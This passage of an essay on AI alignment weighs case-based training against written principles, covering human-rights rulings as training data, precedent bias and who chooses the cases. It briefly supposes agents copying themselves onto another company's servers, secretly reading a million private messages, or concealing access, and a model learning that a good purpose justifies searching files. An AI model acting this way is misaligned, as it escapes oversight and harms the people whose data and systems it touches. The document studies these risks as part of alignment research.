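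Caputo criticizes principles because a model told to be "fair" takes the word's meaning from its training data, where majority views dominate. Nobody can tell in advance how the model will apply the word to a new situation. Cases make the meaning more definite. But any two cases are alike in countless ways, so the model also needs some principle for deciding which similarities matter.

His proposal begins with principles that members of the public have chosen. A language model would generate borderline situations for each principle, and people would decide how the principle applies and explain why. If people who started from different principles reached the same verdict on a case, that case would become a fixed point for training. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

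These agreements would be useful but limited. Suppose two overseers both condemn the agent in Case A, one because of the access and the other because of the concealment. They will still disagree about Situation E. The training set should record both reasons, because their shared verdict alone would not show the model this disagreement.

### Learning prohibitions from human-rights rulings

Courts have already judged thousands of disputes about serious wrongs. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes using those rulings to teach AI systems what they must not do. The proposal covers negative rights, which protect people from interference and include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. It leaves to governments the positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as education.

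Under the proposal, an act complies with human rights if a designated system of courts would judge that it does. Before acting, an AI system would predict that judgment and discard any plan that seemed likely to violate a right. Real courts would step in only occasionally, and their rulings would provide the correct answers for training. The proposal is attractive because most countries already accept some version of these rights but disagree about human values more generally.

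Bajgar and Horenovsky offer no finished technical method and did not build the system they propose. Valvoda and colleagues' network did a small part of the task by predicting violations in European Court of Human Rights cases. But it worked from judgments about past events, and no agent used its predictions to choose its actions.

Most human-rights rulings concern what governments may do, and courts often allow a government to limit a right for the sake of something else, such as national security. A model might learn from these cases that a good enough purpose justifies searching someone's files. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that only a public authority should make that kind of judgment, unless the law has already defined the exception. The model would therefore have to learn who was allowed to act in each case as well as what they were allowed to do.

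The proposal is also in tension with itself over how strictly an AI system should respect rights. It treats rights as limits that the system may never cross to achieve its goals. However, to deal with uncertainty, it suggests attaching a very high but finite penalty to violations and weighing it like any other penalty. A system that did this would risk violating a right if the reward were large enough. An absolute ban would also be difficult to apply, since almost every act carries a tiny risk of harming someone.

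### Bias in past decisions

An AI system trained on English rulings from the 1980s would have learned that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Any method that reproduces past decisions will reproduce their injustices. Mazzoni and Failla warn of this risk, and add that showing people which precedents a model used makes it visible but doesn't remove it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that bias can also come from the written policy or the model.

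Defenders of cases can reply that written rules only move the bias somewhere harder to see. If a rule leaves the meaning of "fair" to the model, nobody can look up the decision that went wrong. With a case library, the overseers can find the precedent, overrule it and change its label, as Lu and colleagues did for a whole policy. This reply works best when the cases stay in a library outside the model, because deleting a case from the files doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

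The reply also assumes that someone can recognise a biased decision, but such a decision may look reasonable on its own. If overseers tend to punish agents more harshly when a senior manager complains, only a comparison across many cases will reveal it. One way to test for this bias is to submit the same case twice, changing only the complainant's rank, and see whether the verdict changes.

Near-identical cases make the problem worse when a system decides by a vote among past cases. Lu and colleagues recommend against filling a library with them, because one repeated mistake can then outvote all the other cases.

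### Acts that no human has committed

The record of human wrongs is long, but AI systems can do things that people can't. An agent might copy itself to another company's servers, or read a million private messages in an hour without telling anyone what they contain. Courts have judged people who read other people's letters, but the harm in those cases depended partly on how much one person could read and remember. A model that relies on the nearest human case could easily treat reading a million messages as a minor intrusion.

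Bajgar and Horenovsky expect that AI will require new rights. They mention proposals for a right to mental privacy and a right to mental security, which would include not being lied to by AI systems. They also argue that general rights will work better in unforeseen cases than a collection of narrow rules, each written after something has gone wrong. That seems right for familiar kinds of harm, as a right to property covers theft by any method. It is less clear for acts that would be acceptable individually but are harmful in large numbers.

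Invented cases can fill some of the gaps. The overseers could ask a model to write a version of Case C in which the agent performs the same agreed and repaired act on 10,000 systems at once, and then decide whether they would still clear it. This works only for dangers that a person or model thinks of in advance. For other dangers, the agent needs a rule like the one for posts without a match, so that it stops and asks when no case in the record is similar enough. The overseers would have to set the similarity threshold high, because a superficial resemblance to an old case would mislead the agent.

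### Who chooses the cases

A collection of cases reflects the people who selected them and decided which facts to vary. Caputo objects that experts decide which facts to vary in *Case Repositories*, so the cases may leave out differences that matter to other people. He would drop the experts' step and let a language model explore the possibilities while the public judges the results.

That would broaden participation but lose some expert knowledge. A lawyer knows that special privacy rules may apply when children play a game, but a member of the public who doesn't know this may see no reason to ask whether children play it. The language model that generates the variations would also choose what to vary, and its training data would influence those choices. It seems better to let experts, the public and the model all propose differences, and to record who proposed each one.

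Written rules have the same problem, because someone has to choose them too. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a constitution. Caputo notes that the result followed the majority where two groups of participants disagreed. Cases could preserve such a disagreement by recording that the groups judged the same act differently.

Chen and Zhang similarly gave each community its own precedents, which suits a forum whose members can leave. This works less well for the overseers, because the outsider who loses data in Case B never joined the community whose precedents the agent follows. The overseers therefore need such outsiders to help choose the cases, as well as the company that owns the agent and the customers who use it.
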